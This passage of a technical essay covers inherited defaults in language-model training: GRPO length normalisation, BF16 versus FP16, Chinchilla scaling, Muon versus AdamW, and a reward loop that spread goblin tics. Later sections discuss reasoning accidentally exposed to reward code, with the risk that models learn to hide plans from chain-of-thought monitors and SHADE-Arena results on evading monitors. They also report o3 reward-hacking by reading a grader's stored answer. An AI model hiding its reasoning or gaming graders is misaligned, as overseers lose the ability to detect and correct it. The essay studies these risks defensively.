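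Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to the factor $1/|o_i|$, which divides by the length of the answer. PPO's objective adds up the terms for all tokens without this division. For two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1, the table compares dividing by the answer's own length with dividing by a constant of 1,000.

| Penalty | Wrong answer of 100 tokens | Wrong answer of 1,000 tokens |
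|---|---|---|
| own length, per token | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| own length, whole answer | 1 | 1 |
| constant, per token | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| constant, whole answer | 0.1 | 1 |

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a wrong answer that is ten times as long gets a tenth of the penalty on each token. Among correct answers, each token of a short answer gets a larger push than each token of a long one. Training should therefore favor short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

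Liu and colleagues then looked at five popular open-source implementations of PPO. All five divided by the length of the answer, although the PPO formula does not, and this mismatch existed before DeepSeek published GRPO. Liu and colleagues tentatively trace the division to pretraining code, where it is harmless. Every sequence in pretraining has the same length, so averaging over its tokens only divides the loss by a constant, which helps numerical stability. Answers in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same operation changes what the model learns.

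Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, replaces $|o_i|$ with a constant such as the maximum answer length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 if eight are correct but 0.24 if only one is, so the harder question's rewards count about twice as much.

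Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and reasoned about as well as the one trained with GRPO. Many researchers had taken longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work, so part of what they saw as progress may have come from the loss function. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it can't separate their effects, but dividing by length would be expected to make wrong answers longer.

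### Later evidence for and against the correction

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found the predicted problem in one model but not in another. With GRPO's division, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained unstably, and its wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. Training was stable for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek's R1. The models probably differed because their answer lengths varied by different amounts. The standard deviation of length among answers to the same question was 110% of the mean for the first model and 45% for the second.

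The direction of the effect also depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, the model's shorter outputs were more likely to earn a positive advantage, so dividing by output length pushed it to report fewer objects. Its developers therefore divided by Dr. GRPO's constant instead.

Other researchers defend dividing by answer length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends giving every answer equal weight. It argues that giving every token equal weight makes answers longer because long answers then dominate the update. In the table above, the long answer does count ten times as much as the short one when the divisor is a constant. But Liu and colleagues derive equal weight per token from the gradient of the expected reward, so on average the update should not favor length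 itself. An individual run can still drift, because a few very long answers make the update noisier.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, compared the two approaches. To weight every token equally, they divided by the total number of tokens in the group. They point out that if wrong answers are on average twice as long as correct ones, the push away from wrong answers is twice as strong as the push towards correct ones. GRPO's division keeps the two pushes balanced but gives each token of a long answer less weight. Their own method averages over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks.

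| Model | Training questions | Equal weight per answer | Equal weight per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17k | 34.46% | 33.64% | 34.24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Polaris | 31.72% | 32.92% | 33.19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-17k | 44.81% | 43.60% | 46.95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Polaris | 46.14% | 43.49% | 46.40% |

Equal weight per answer finished ahead of equal weight per token in three of the four settings, but equal weight per token was ahead in three of four at the best point of each run. The ranking therefore depends on when the developer stops training. Huang and colleagues conclude that equal weight per token suits the Qwen2.5 model, whose answers vary more in length, and that equal weight per answer suits the Qwen3 model, which has a larger gap between wrong and correct answers. The first row of the table does not fit that conclusion, the gaps between the two methods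 are small, and the table does not include the spread between seeds.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two seeds, and the standard method reached 52.6%. Dr. GRPO's average gain was smaller than the difference between its two seeds, so it could be due to chance.

Nobody seems to have examined the division before it spread. It can make wrong answers longer, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain and depends on the model. Removing it does not guarantee short answers. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with equal weight per token, its answers to a set of competition problems averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and 19.5% were correct. With an explicit penalty on length, the model got 24.7% right, and its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens.

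The replacement is already becoming a default too. In 2025, Liu and colleagues listed verl, a widely used codebase, among those that divided by answer length. A year later, according to Huang and colleagues, verl gave every token equal weight by default. In their tests, equal weighting was not reliably better.

### A number format chosen for pretraining

A default can also have good evidence behind it and still fail at a later stage of training. Most developers store a model's numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format from Google that succeeded FP16. Both use one bit for the sign and divide the other 15 between range and precision.

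| Property | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| bits for range | 8 | 5 |
| bits for precision | 7 | 10 |
| largest number | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | about 66,000 |
| smallest positive number at full precision | $1.2\times10^{-38}$ | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) explains why developers chose BF16 over FP16. Many gradients are so small that FP16 rounds them to zero. Developers can prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by it afterwards, but they then have to keep the factor synchronized across all the chips in a large run. BF16's wide range makes this scaling unnecessary, so pretraining became simpler and more stable.

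Reinforcement learning has a different weak point. Developers use one program to write answers quickly and another to calculate the updates. Both hold the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different ways and so round differently. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the writing program gives an answer $y$, and $\pi$ the probability that the training program gives it. The update assumes that the two are equal, but small differences multiply along the answer:

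$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

If every token's probability were off by 0.1% in the same direction, the ratio would be 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 3,000 after 8,000. Real errors partly cancel, but Qi and colleagues found that under BF16 the mismatch still grew as answers got longer. FP16 can represent numbers eight times as finely as BF16, and using it made the mismatch about 24 times smaller. FP16's narrow range is less of a problem in post-training, because pretraining has already settled how large the model's weights and activations are.

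The researchers tested the effect on training with 1,460 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. Because the model can already sometimes solve these questions, a sound training method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. They ran most methods in two codebases, verl and Oat.

| Format | Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
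| BF16 | GRPO (Dr. GRPO version) | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | collapsed |
| BF16 | GRPO with a correction for each token | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | collapsed |
| BF16 | GRPO with a correction for each answer | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 | basic policy gradient | 99% | stable |

The FP16 model also scored 39% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 34% for the best BF16 method. Two checks support the explanation. Training in BF16 but generating the answers in a 32-bit format also prevented the collapse, though it made generation almost three times slower. Without any further training, the model scored about the same in all three formats, so FP16 does not by itself produce better answers.

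With FP16, the differences between the training methods almost disappeared. Researchers had been designing corrections for a problem that came largely from the number format, and some of those corrections add about 25% to the compute needed for training. A developer who compares such methods under BF16 may mainly be measuring how well each one tolerates rounding.

Nohara and colleagues confirmed the finding independently. Training diverged in both of their attempts with BF16 and a correction, but it was stable with FP16. One later FP16 run with a length penalty also failed, but it succeeded when they repeated it. In preliminary BF16 experiments on another model, they also reduced the mismatch by making one update per batch of answers instead of several, which was the inherited setting. The number format is therefore not the only default involved.

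Qi and colleagues tested models that included a dense model with 14 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. They warn that much larger models may exceed FP16's range, and they do not claim that the format is best everywhere. Developers therefore tested BF16 in one setting and carried it into another as a default. The harm to training is well measured, but the experiments did not cover safety-relevant behaviour.

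### The goblins in ChatGPT

Another post-training custom is to fine-tune a new model on text that earlier models wrote. This saves work, but it can pass on habits that nobody chose, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" and suggested including them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but the numbers rose much further with GPT-5.4.

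An optional personality called Nerdy, which was supposed to be playful, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained creature words such as "goblin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

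OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, the model writes it more often, and these outputs then become fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

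OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to give its coding tool, Codex, an instruction not to mention them.

The word counts were measured, but the route into later models is partly inferred. Because GPT-5.5's training began so early, the faulty reward may have acted on it directly as well as through the fine-tuning data. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the two routes by training two copies of a model, one with the creature examples and one without.

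Mentions of goblins are harmless, and they were easy to find because anyone can search for a word. A habit such as agreeing too readily with users, or leaving doubts out of an answer, could spread the same way without being tied to any particular word. Staff would be less likely to notice such a habit, and filtering it out of the data would be much harder.

### Reasoning traces exposed to the reward

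Developers who rely on a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour try to keep that reasoning out of the reward, since a model that loses reward for stating a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning. Anthropic has this policy, but in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview it disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

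Anthropic does not know how much the model's reasoning changed because the reward code had access to it. If the code only checked whether a file was correct, this access would have made no difference. In some cases, though, the reward came from preference models, which score text, so the content of the reasoning could have affected the reward.

Anthropic's tests are inconclusive. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics, which suggests that it does not hide information in its choice of words. But in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the model succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long reasoning, compared with about zero for earlier models. The comparison can't show whether the error caused the difference, because Opus 4.6 had it too.

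Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the process more than the error. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning), it counts this as at least the second independent incident. A separate error had already exposed reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures then. It estimates that noticing the newer error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors would have taken a couple of weeks.

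The arithmetic supports the first estimate. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

Whoever reads the sample must also know that the reasoning should not be there. Reading 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000.

Redwood Research says its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic is speculation, and it praises the company for reporting the problem. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, so these incidents may not reflect how careful the company is elsewhere. One of its researchers suspects that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but thinks these accidents are not the main cause.

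OpenAI later disclosed similar errors in several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It had found them by building an automatic scan and running it on past training. It saw no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer largely agrees. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and a general measure of readability stayed fairly constant. The reviewer estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand affected answers, and the grader marked down only those answers, training could remove the mentions without changing the average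 measure. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened.

Exposed reasoning can also affect later models the same way the goblins did. Anthropic starts a new model's training with reasoning that earlier Claude models wrote. Those models learned from still older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the reward code therefore does not remove any habits from earlier models that are already in the training data.

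### Errors and conventions

Exposing the reasoning to the reward code was an error rather than an inherited default, because nobody at Anthropic meant to do it, whereas a developer who inherits BF16 means to use it. An inherited default needs to be tested again, but an error like this needs an audit that compares what the code does with what the developers intended. Developers don't need to prove that the error does harm before fixing it.

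The two can still look the same from outside. Both can persist through several models because training continues, the reward rises, and nothing prompts anyone to look. One can also turn into the other. In the PPO codebases, dividing by the answer's length departed from the formula, but once GRPO's published objective included the division, anyone who divided by length was implementing the method correctly.

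| Case | Examined before it spread? | Harm | How it came to light | A quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| division by length | apparently not | longer wrong answers measured, effect on accuracy uncertain | researchers compared code with the formula | compute the loss for a short wrong answer and a padded copy |
| BF16 | yes, for pretraining | unstable training and lower accuracy measured | researchers looked for the cause of known instability | compare one answer's probability in both programs |
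| goblin reward | its preference for creatures was unknown | word counts measured, route into later models partly inferred | users and staff noticed the words | score an answer with and without the word |
| exposed reasoning | no, and it broke Anthropic's policy | unknown | Anthropic's description of the error does not explain | change only the reasoning and see whether the reward moves |

Redwood Research proposes the check for exposed reasoning, and the same idea works in the other cases. Developers change one thing that should not matter and see whether the result changes. They can run such checks automatically before training starts. If a grader's scores vary from one reading to the next, developers need to repeat the check enough times to tell a real effect from that variation. The checks also cover only properties that somebody has thought to list, and few people would have listed goblins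 before November 2025.

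## Changing a default without losing what depends on it

After a convincing re-test, someone still has to put the new setting into a working system, where older models, training code and safety tools may all depend on the old one. Two recent changes happened at very different speeds. Developers dropped a rule about model size soon after the evidence against it appeared, but the move from AdamW to Muon has taken several generations of models and is still incomplete.

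### The 2020 rule for model size

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) recommended "training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data". They advised a developer with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

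| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Developers increased training data even less than the rule called for. MT-NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, so by the rule it should have been trained on about 450 billion tokens, but it was trained on fewer than GPT-3 was. Training on roughly 300 billion tokens seems to have become a separate default.

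In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind re-tested the rule with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

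That comparison was not a clean ablation, because Chinchilla also used AdamW where Gopher had used Adam, a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of the same data. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale. The evidence for the new ratio comes mainly from the smaller models, but other developers could see from Chinchilla that it worked at full size.

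The correction was easy to adopt because developers could keep the same training code, change two numbers and find more text. The resulting model was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it cost much less to run. Within a year, Meta had trained its largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 21 per parameter.

### What caused the error

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's group had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and used the loss at earlier points to estimate what shorter training would achieve. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than in a run whose schedule ended there. Hoffmann's group showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size.

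In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation with over 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 result, then made corrections one after another. The table gives the exponent $a$ in $N \propto C^a$ for one of their two datasets. A value of 0.5 means that model size and the amount of training text grow in equal proportion as compute increases.

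| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent |
|---|---|
| none (reproduction of the 2020 method) | 0.835 |
| count the computation in the output layer | 0.706 |
| shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| tune batch size, learning rate and $\beta_2$, with no decay | 0.497 |

Matching the decay moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final result needed no decay at all. The other corrections mattered more. The 2020 method left out the output layer, which accounts for up to 90% of the computation in the smallest models. The rule was wrong largely because the small models ran with settings that suited larger ones. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the entire ideal training run for some of these models, and the batches were so large that small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

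How much each correction appears to contribute depends on the order in which they are applied, and all of these models had fewer than a billion parameters. Still, the schedule was at most a minor cause. Decay does lower the loss substantially, so Hoffmann's group had found a real flaw, though not the main one. Two years after Porian and colleagues published their runs, the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives the older explanation, attributing the error to extrapolation from early, unfinished training.

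They also found that a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 was too low at batch sizes of 128 and below, which adds to the evidence against that default for small models.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

The correction soon became a new default of 20 tokens per parameter. The original paper's support for that number is less exact than its later use suggests. At Gopher's budget of $5.76\times10^{23}$ operations, one of the paper's three methods gave an optimum of 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, or 22 tokens per parameter. Another gave 40 billion parameters, which at the same budget means 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter.

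*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the loss formula and got about 20 tokens per parameter under each of three ways of counting parameters. This settles a doubt about the original calculation, but it provides little evidence about other data or other kinds of model.

Tests on newer data give different ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that 10 to 12 tokens per parameter worked best on two more recent web datasets. *Skaling* (2026) found that the best ratio falls as compute budgets grow. At $2\times10^{25}$ operations, it estimates 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, whereas a formula of Chinchilla's type fitted to the same runs gives about 380. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond the data, so the size of the gap is more informative than either number.

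The best ratio also depends on what the model is for. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that memorisation in these models kept improving with fewer tokens per parameter, while reasoning was best near 20. The rule is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because parameters can be counted in total or only if they are active for a given token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 21 tokens per parameter or about 670 per active parameter.

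Even where 20 tokens per parameter is the right ratio, it only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which is a good reason to train a smaller model for longer. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, by the figures in *Agentic Large Language Models*. A developer can reasonably use 20 to set the length of a small experiment, but should estimate the ratio again before an expensive run.

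### Muon in large models

Muon came out in 2024. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have since used it to train large models, and each had to change something else as well.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a modified version of Muon called MuonClip. Attention scores can grow so large during training that the model becomes unstable. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits MuonClip with stabilising training at this scale by keeping the scores under control.

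In *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu reports using Muon for everything except the word embeddings, biases and normalisation weights. Its developers observed faster convergence and found that Muon tolerated larger batches, and they raised the batch size from 16 to 64 million tokens. They kept much of the old recipe, including a weight decay of 0.1 and cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate. They tested the newer schedule that holds the rate constant before dropping it, but rejected it because models trained with it did worse on general benchmarks. This re-tested the schedule's shape, but the report gives no comparison for the 10% endpoint, which other groups have found too high with AdamW.

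DeepSeek avoided the attention problem differently. Its V4 models normalise the vectors before attention compares them, so *DeepSeek-V4* needs no clipping. DeepSeek also made Muon's central calculation more exact. The usual coefficients bring an update's singular values only roughly to 1. DeepSeek runs eight steps with those coefficients and then two with another set, which turn a value $s$ into

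$$2s - 1.5s^3 + 0.5s^5.$$

A value of 0.7 becomes 0.97 after the first of these steps and almost exactly 1 after the second.

The next model moved further from AdamW. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* applies Muon separately to each attention head's query and key weights, which worked better than treating all heads as one matrix. For the embeddings and the output layer, it replaces Adam with a method that evens out update sizes across rows and columns. AdamW now trains only small parts such as normalisation weights and biases. DeepSeek also replaced a convolution in the image encoder's first layer with a plain matrix so that Muon could train it. Developers are therefore starting to choose architectures that suit Muon, the same kind of selection that Orabona suspected in Adam's case.

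The software had to change too, because common training systems save memory by splitting each matrix across many chips, and Muon needs the whole matrix to calculate its update. DeepSeek wrote a new scheme for distributing the work. A smaller team without its own training system would find writing one harder than changing a token count.

### What a change of optimiser costs in fine-tuning

A team that adopts Muon will often have to fine-tune an open model pretrained with Adam. In May 2026, Qu and colleagues measured the effect of switching optimizers this way by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged results over three seeds. They also tested the models on common-sense questions to see how much earlier knowledge they retained.

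| Method | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | not reported | 63.5% |
| Adam, all weights | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| Muon, all weights | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Adam, LoRA | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| Muon, LoRA | 59.6% | 56.9% |

When all weights were fine-tuned, models trained with Muon learned less mathematics and forgot more than those trained with Adam. But fine-tuning with Adam also lowered common-sense accuracy by 6.7 points, and switching to Muon lowered it by only 1.4 more. LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, closed the gap in mathematics and reduced the forgetting. However, the score with Adam on a programming test fell from 35.6% when all weights were trained to 27.9% with LoRA.

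The problem also occurs when a model pretrained with Muon is fine-tuned with Adam. Qu and colleagues pretrained two models of 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each on Wikipedia text with both optimisers. Each model did better with the optimiser it was pretrained with, and the gap was larger for the Muon model. This rules out the explanation that Muon is simply bad at fine-tuning. In 2025, Moonshot had already reported worse results from switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning in models of 16 billion parameters.

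After full fine-tuning on mathematics or code, the cosine distance from the original weights was also 5.6 to 7.4 times as large for Muon's models as for Adam's. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights moved further tended to lose more of their refusals, so a team switching from Adam to Muon should repeat its refusal tests. Neither study tested whether the larger movement under Muon weakens refusals.

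Muon has done better in reinforcement learning, at least in one setting. In July 2026, Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based simulation. With the smallest model and a high learning rate, the success rate late in training was 11 to 24 percentage points higher with Muon than with AdamW, depending on the training objective.

Much of this depended on step size. At its high learning rate, Muon changed the weights about 3.5 times as much per update as AdamW did. In one comparison, AdamW succeeded on 38% of tasks and Muon on 66%, but rescaling Muon's updates to roughly AdamW's size lowered its success rate to 26%. The rescaling also changed how the updates were divided among layers, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of step size. AdamW lost almost all its success at five times its usual learning rate, but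 in a test with the three-billion-parameter model, tripling the rate was safe and nearly closed the gap in learning speed.

A team that has to mix the two optimisers should search for a new learning rate, even with LoRA, and keep the old model available until the new one passes the same capability and safety tests.

### Defaults that safety work relies on

Some defaults are worth keeping even when an alternative gives a lower loss. Reasoning in readable text is the clearest example. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning gives developers a valuable but fragile way to notice when a model intends to misbehave.

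The argument rests partly on the architecture. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it must write down intermediate results and read them back. If a task is hard enough, the plan has to appear in the text, where a person or another model can inspect it.

Researchers have proposed models that reason without text by feeding an internal vector back in as the next input. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536. Such a model might therefore reason better with the same computing power, but nobody could read its reasoning. An ordinary ablation would measure the gain in accuracy but not the loss of readability.

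Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well monitors can use a model's written reasoning and consider the result when choosing how to train and deploy the model. They do not claim that this reasoning is always complete or honest. One way to measure the effect of a design change is to give the old and new designs the same tasks with a known form of misbehaviour and count how often a monitor catches it. With 200 cases for each design, a fall in detection from 90% to 80% would be clearly larger than expected from chance alone.

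Interpretability tools depend on defaults in a similar way. Many read the residual stream, but DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel streams instead of one, so a tool built for one stream needs adjustment before it can be applied to the four. Each layer still receives a single combined vector of the usual width, which researchers could try reading instead. The work is manageable, but it has to be done before anyone relies on the tool to inspect the new model.

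Developers who protect a default should still allow changes to it. They can keep a list of the safety methods in use and the design features each one needs. Anyone who proposes changing one of those features then has to show that the methods that need it still work, or provide replacements that work equally well.

### Which defaults to test first

No team can re-test every default, so it makes sense to prioritize them by how much harm a bad default could do, how likely it is to be wrong, and how many resources the test requires. A default is more likely to be wrong if the evidence for it is old or comes from a very different setting. The table applies these criteria to five defaults, listed in the order a developer concerned with safety might test them.

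| Default | Possible harm | Cost of a test | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning rate copied for fine-tuning | weaker refusals | a few fine-tuning runs | 2025, models of about three to seven billion parameters |
| toxicity filter | more toxic output, or poorer recognition of it | several small pretraining runs | 2023, 1.5 billion parameters |
| AdamW instead of Muon in pretraining | unknown effect on refusals | several pretraining runs, tuned on both sides | no direct test of safety found |
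| $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | higher loss, unknown effect on safety | several small pretraining runs | 2024 and 2025, small models, loss only |
| SwiGLU instead of GEGLU | probably very little | several small pretraining runs | 2026, up to three billion parameters |

The fine-tuning learning rate comes first because its harm has been measured and testing it takes little compute. SwiGLU comes last because repeated tests have found little difference. A developer with other aims would choose another order; one about to spend millions on pretraining might put $\beta_2$ before the toxicity filter.

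### A budget for one default

Suppose a developer wants to compare AdamW's usual betas, 0.9 and 0.95, with 0.95 for both. The developer trains models of 400 million and one billion parameters for the lengths that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for those sizes. At each size, the developer tries three learning rates with each pair of betas, then repeats the best one with two more seeds. That makes five runs per pair, or ten per size.

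The estimate assumes a chip that performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

| Item | 400 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| tokens per run | 8.0 billion | 20.2 billion |
| operations per run | $1.92\times10^{19}$ | $1.21\times10^{20}$ |
| chip-hours per run | 13 | 84 |
| six runs to find the learning rates | 80 | 504 |
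| four runs with further seeds | 53 | 336 |
| safety training and tests for six models | 12 | 12 |
| total chip-hours | 145 | 852 |

The review takes about 1,000 chip-hours, which costs roughly 3,000 dollars at three dollars an hour. By the $6ND$ formula, that is about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The safety tests account for only about 2% of the total, because most of the computation goes into training the models, which the developer has already done. Two chip-hours per model is enough for a short fine-tuning run and a few thousand test prompts. Staff time would probably cost more than the chips.

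If repeated runs vary in loss by about 0.003, as Min's did, three seeds on each side of the comparison can reveal a difference of about 0.007 or more. Safety results will be less precise. Models this small can show large changes in refusals or toxic output, but not deception over a long task. More demanding tests require a larger released model.

The developer should decide beforehand what to do about each possible result. If the new betas are clearly better at both sizes, a larger test is worthwhile. One run at ten billion parameters would take about 8,500 chip-hours, more than eight times as many as the whole small review, so it should follow the small tests. If neither size shows a difference, the developer should keep the old default and record the result.

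### Null results and open experiments

Other developers can use a null result only if they can find it. A published null result should give the range of settings tested, the number of seeds and the smallest difference the test could have detected. Without that smallest difference, readers can't tell whether the settings perform equally well or the test was too weak to separate them.

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, is a good example to follow. Its researchers describe an experiment in a public issue before they run it, then attach the code and results, including those from failed runs. This makes it harder to forget a failed test or to change its purpose afterwards. The Allen Institute also helps by publishing the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models, so an outsider can start from a partly trained model and change a later stage without repeating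 all of pretraining.

Open projects cannot settle every question, because testing a change to the first steps of training still requires a new run, and the largest open experiments are smaller than the main runs at leading companies. Those companies could publish the small ablations behind their training recipes without releasing the final models.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents can do much of this work, including days of tests on constants that already seem to work, which few people would run themselves. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) gives an agent the code for training a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if validation loss improves, and repeats. Karpathy reported that in two days of these experiments on one of his models, the agent found about 20 improvements that also helped a larger model, including changes to AdamW's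 betas.

This loop has some of the weaknesses of hurried human research. Five-minute runs favour changes that speed up early learning, and the ranking may reverse in longer runs. An agent that tries many changes will also find some that look better by chance. If it tries 100 changes that have no real effect, the best will typically look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the baseline. Karpathy's check on a larger model was therefore important evidence.

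Agents may also manipulate the measurement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, the model was supposed to write a fast program, but it searched the grader's memory for the answer the grader had already computed and returned that. Newer models may behave differently, but the incentive remains whenever an agent can reach the code that scores it.

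An agent rewarded for finding improvements could easily exploit a careless comparison of defaults by tuning the new setting thoroughly and the old one hardly at all, without breaking any rule it had been given. The developer should fix the tuning budget for both settings, keep the scoring code and the final test text out of the agent's reach, repeat the winning change with new seeds, and have a person read the changed code. Agents are well suited to running the 20 experiments in the budget above, as long as they don't also decide what counts as success.

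When an agent searches thousands of training recipes, validation loss should not be its only score. If it is, the agent will accept any decline in safety that comes with a lower loss. Adding refusal tests to the search would help, but the agent could learn to satisfy those particular tests, so the developer needs a separate set for the final decision.

### Documenting the reasons

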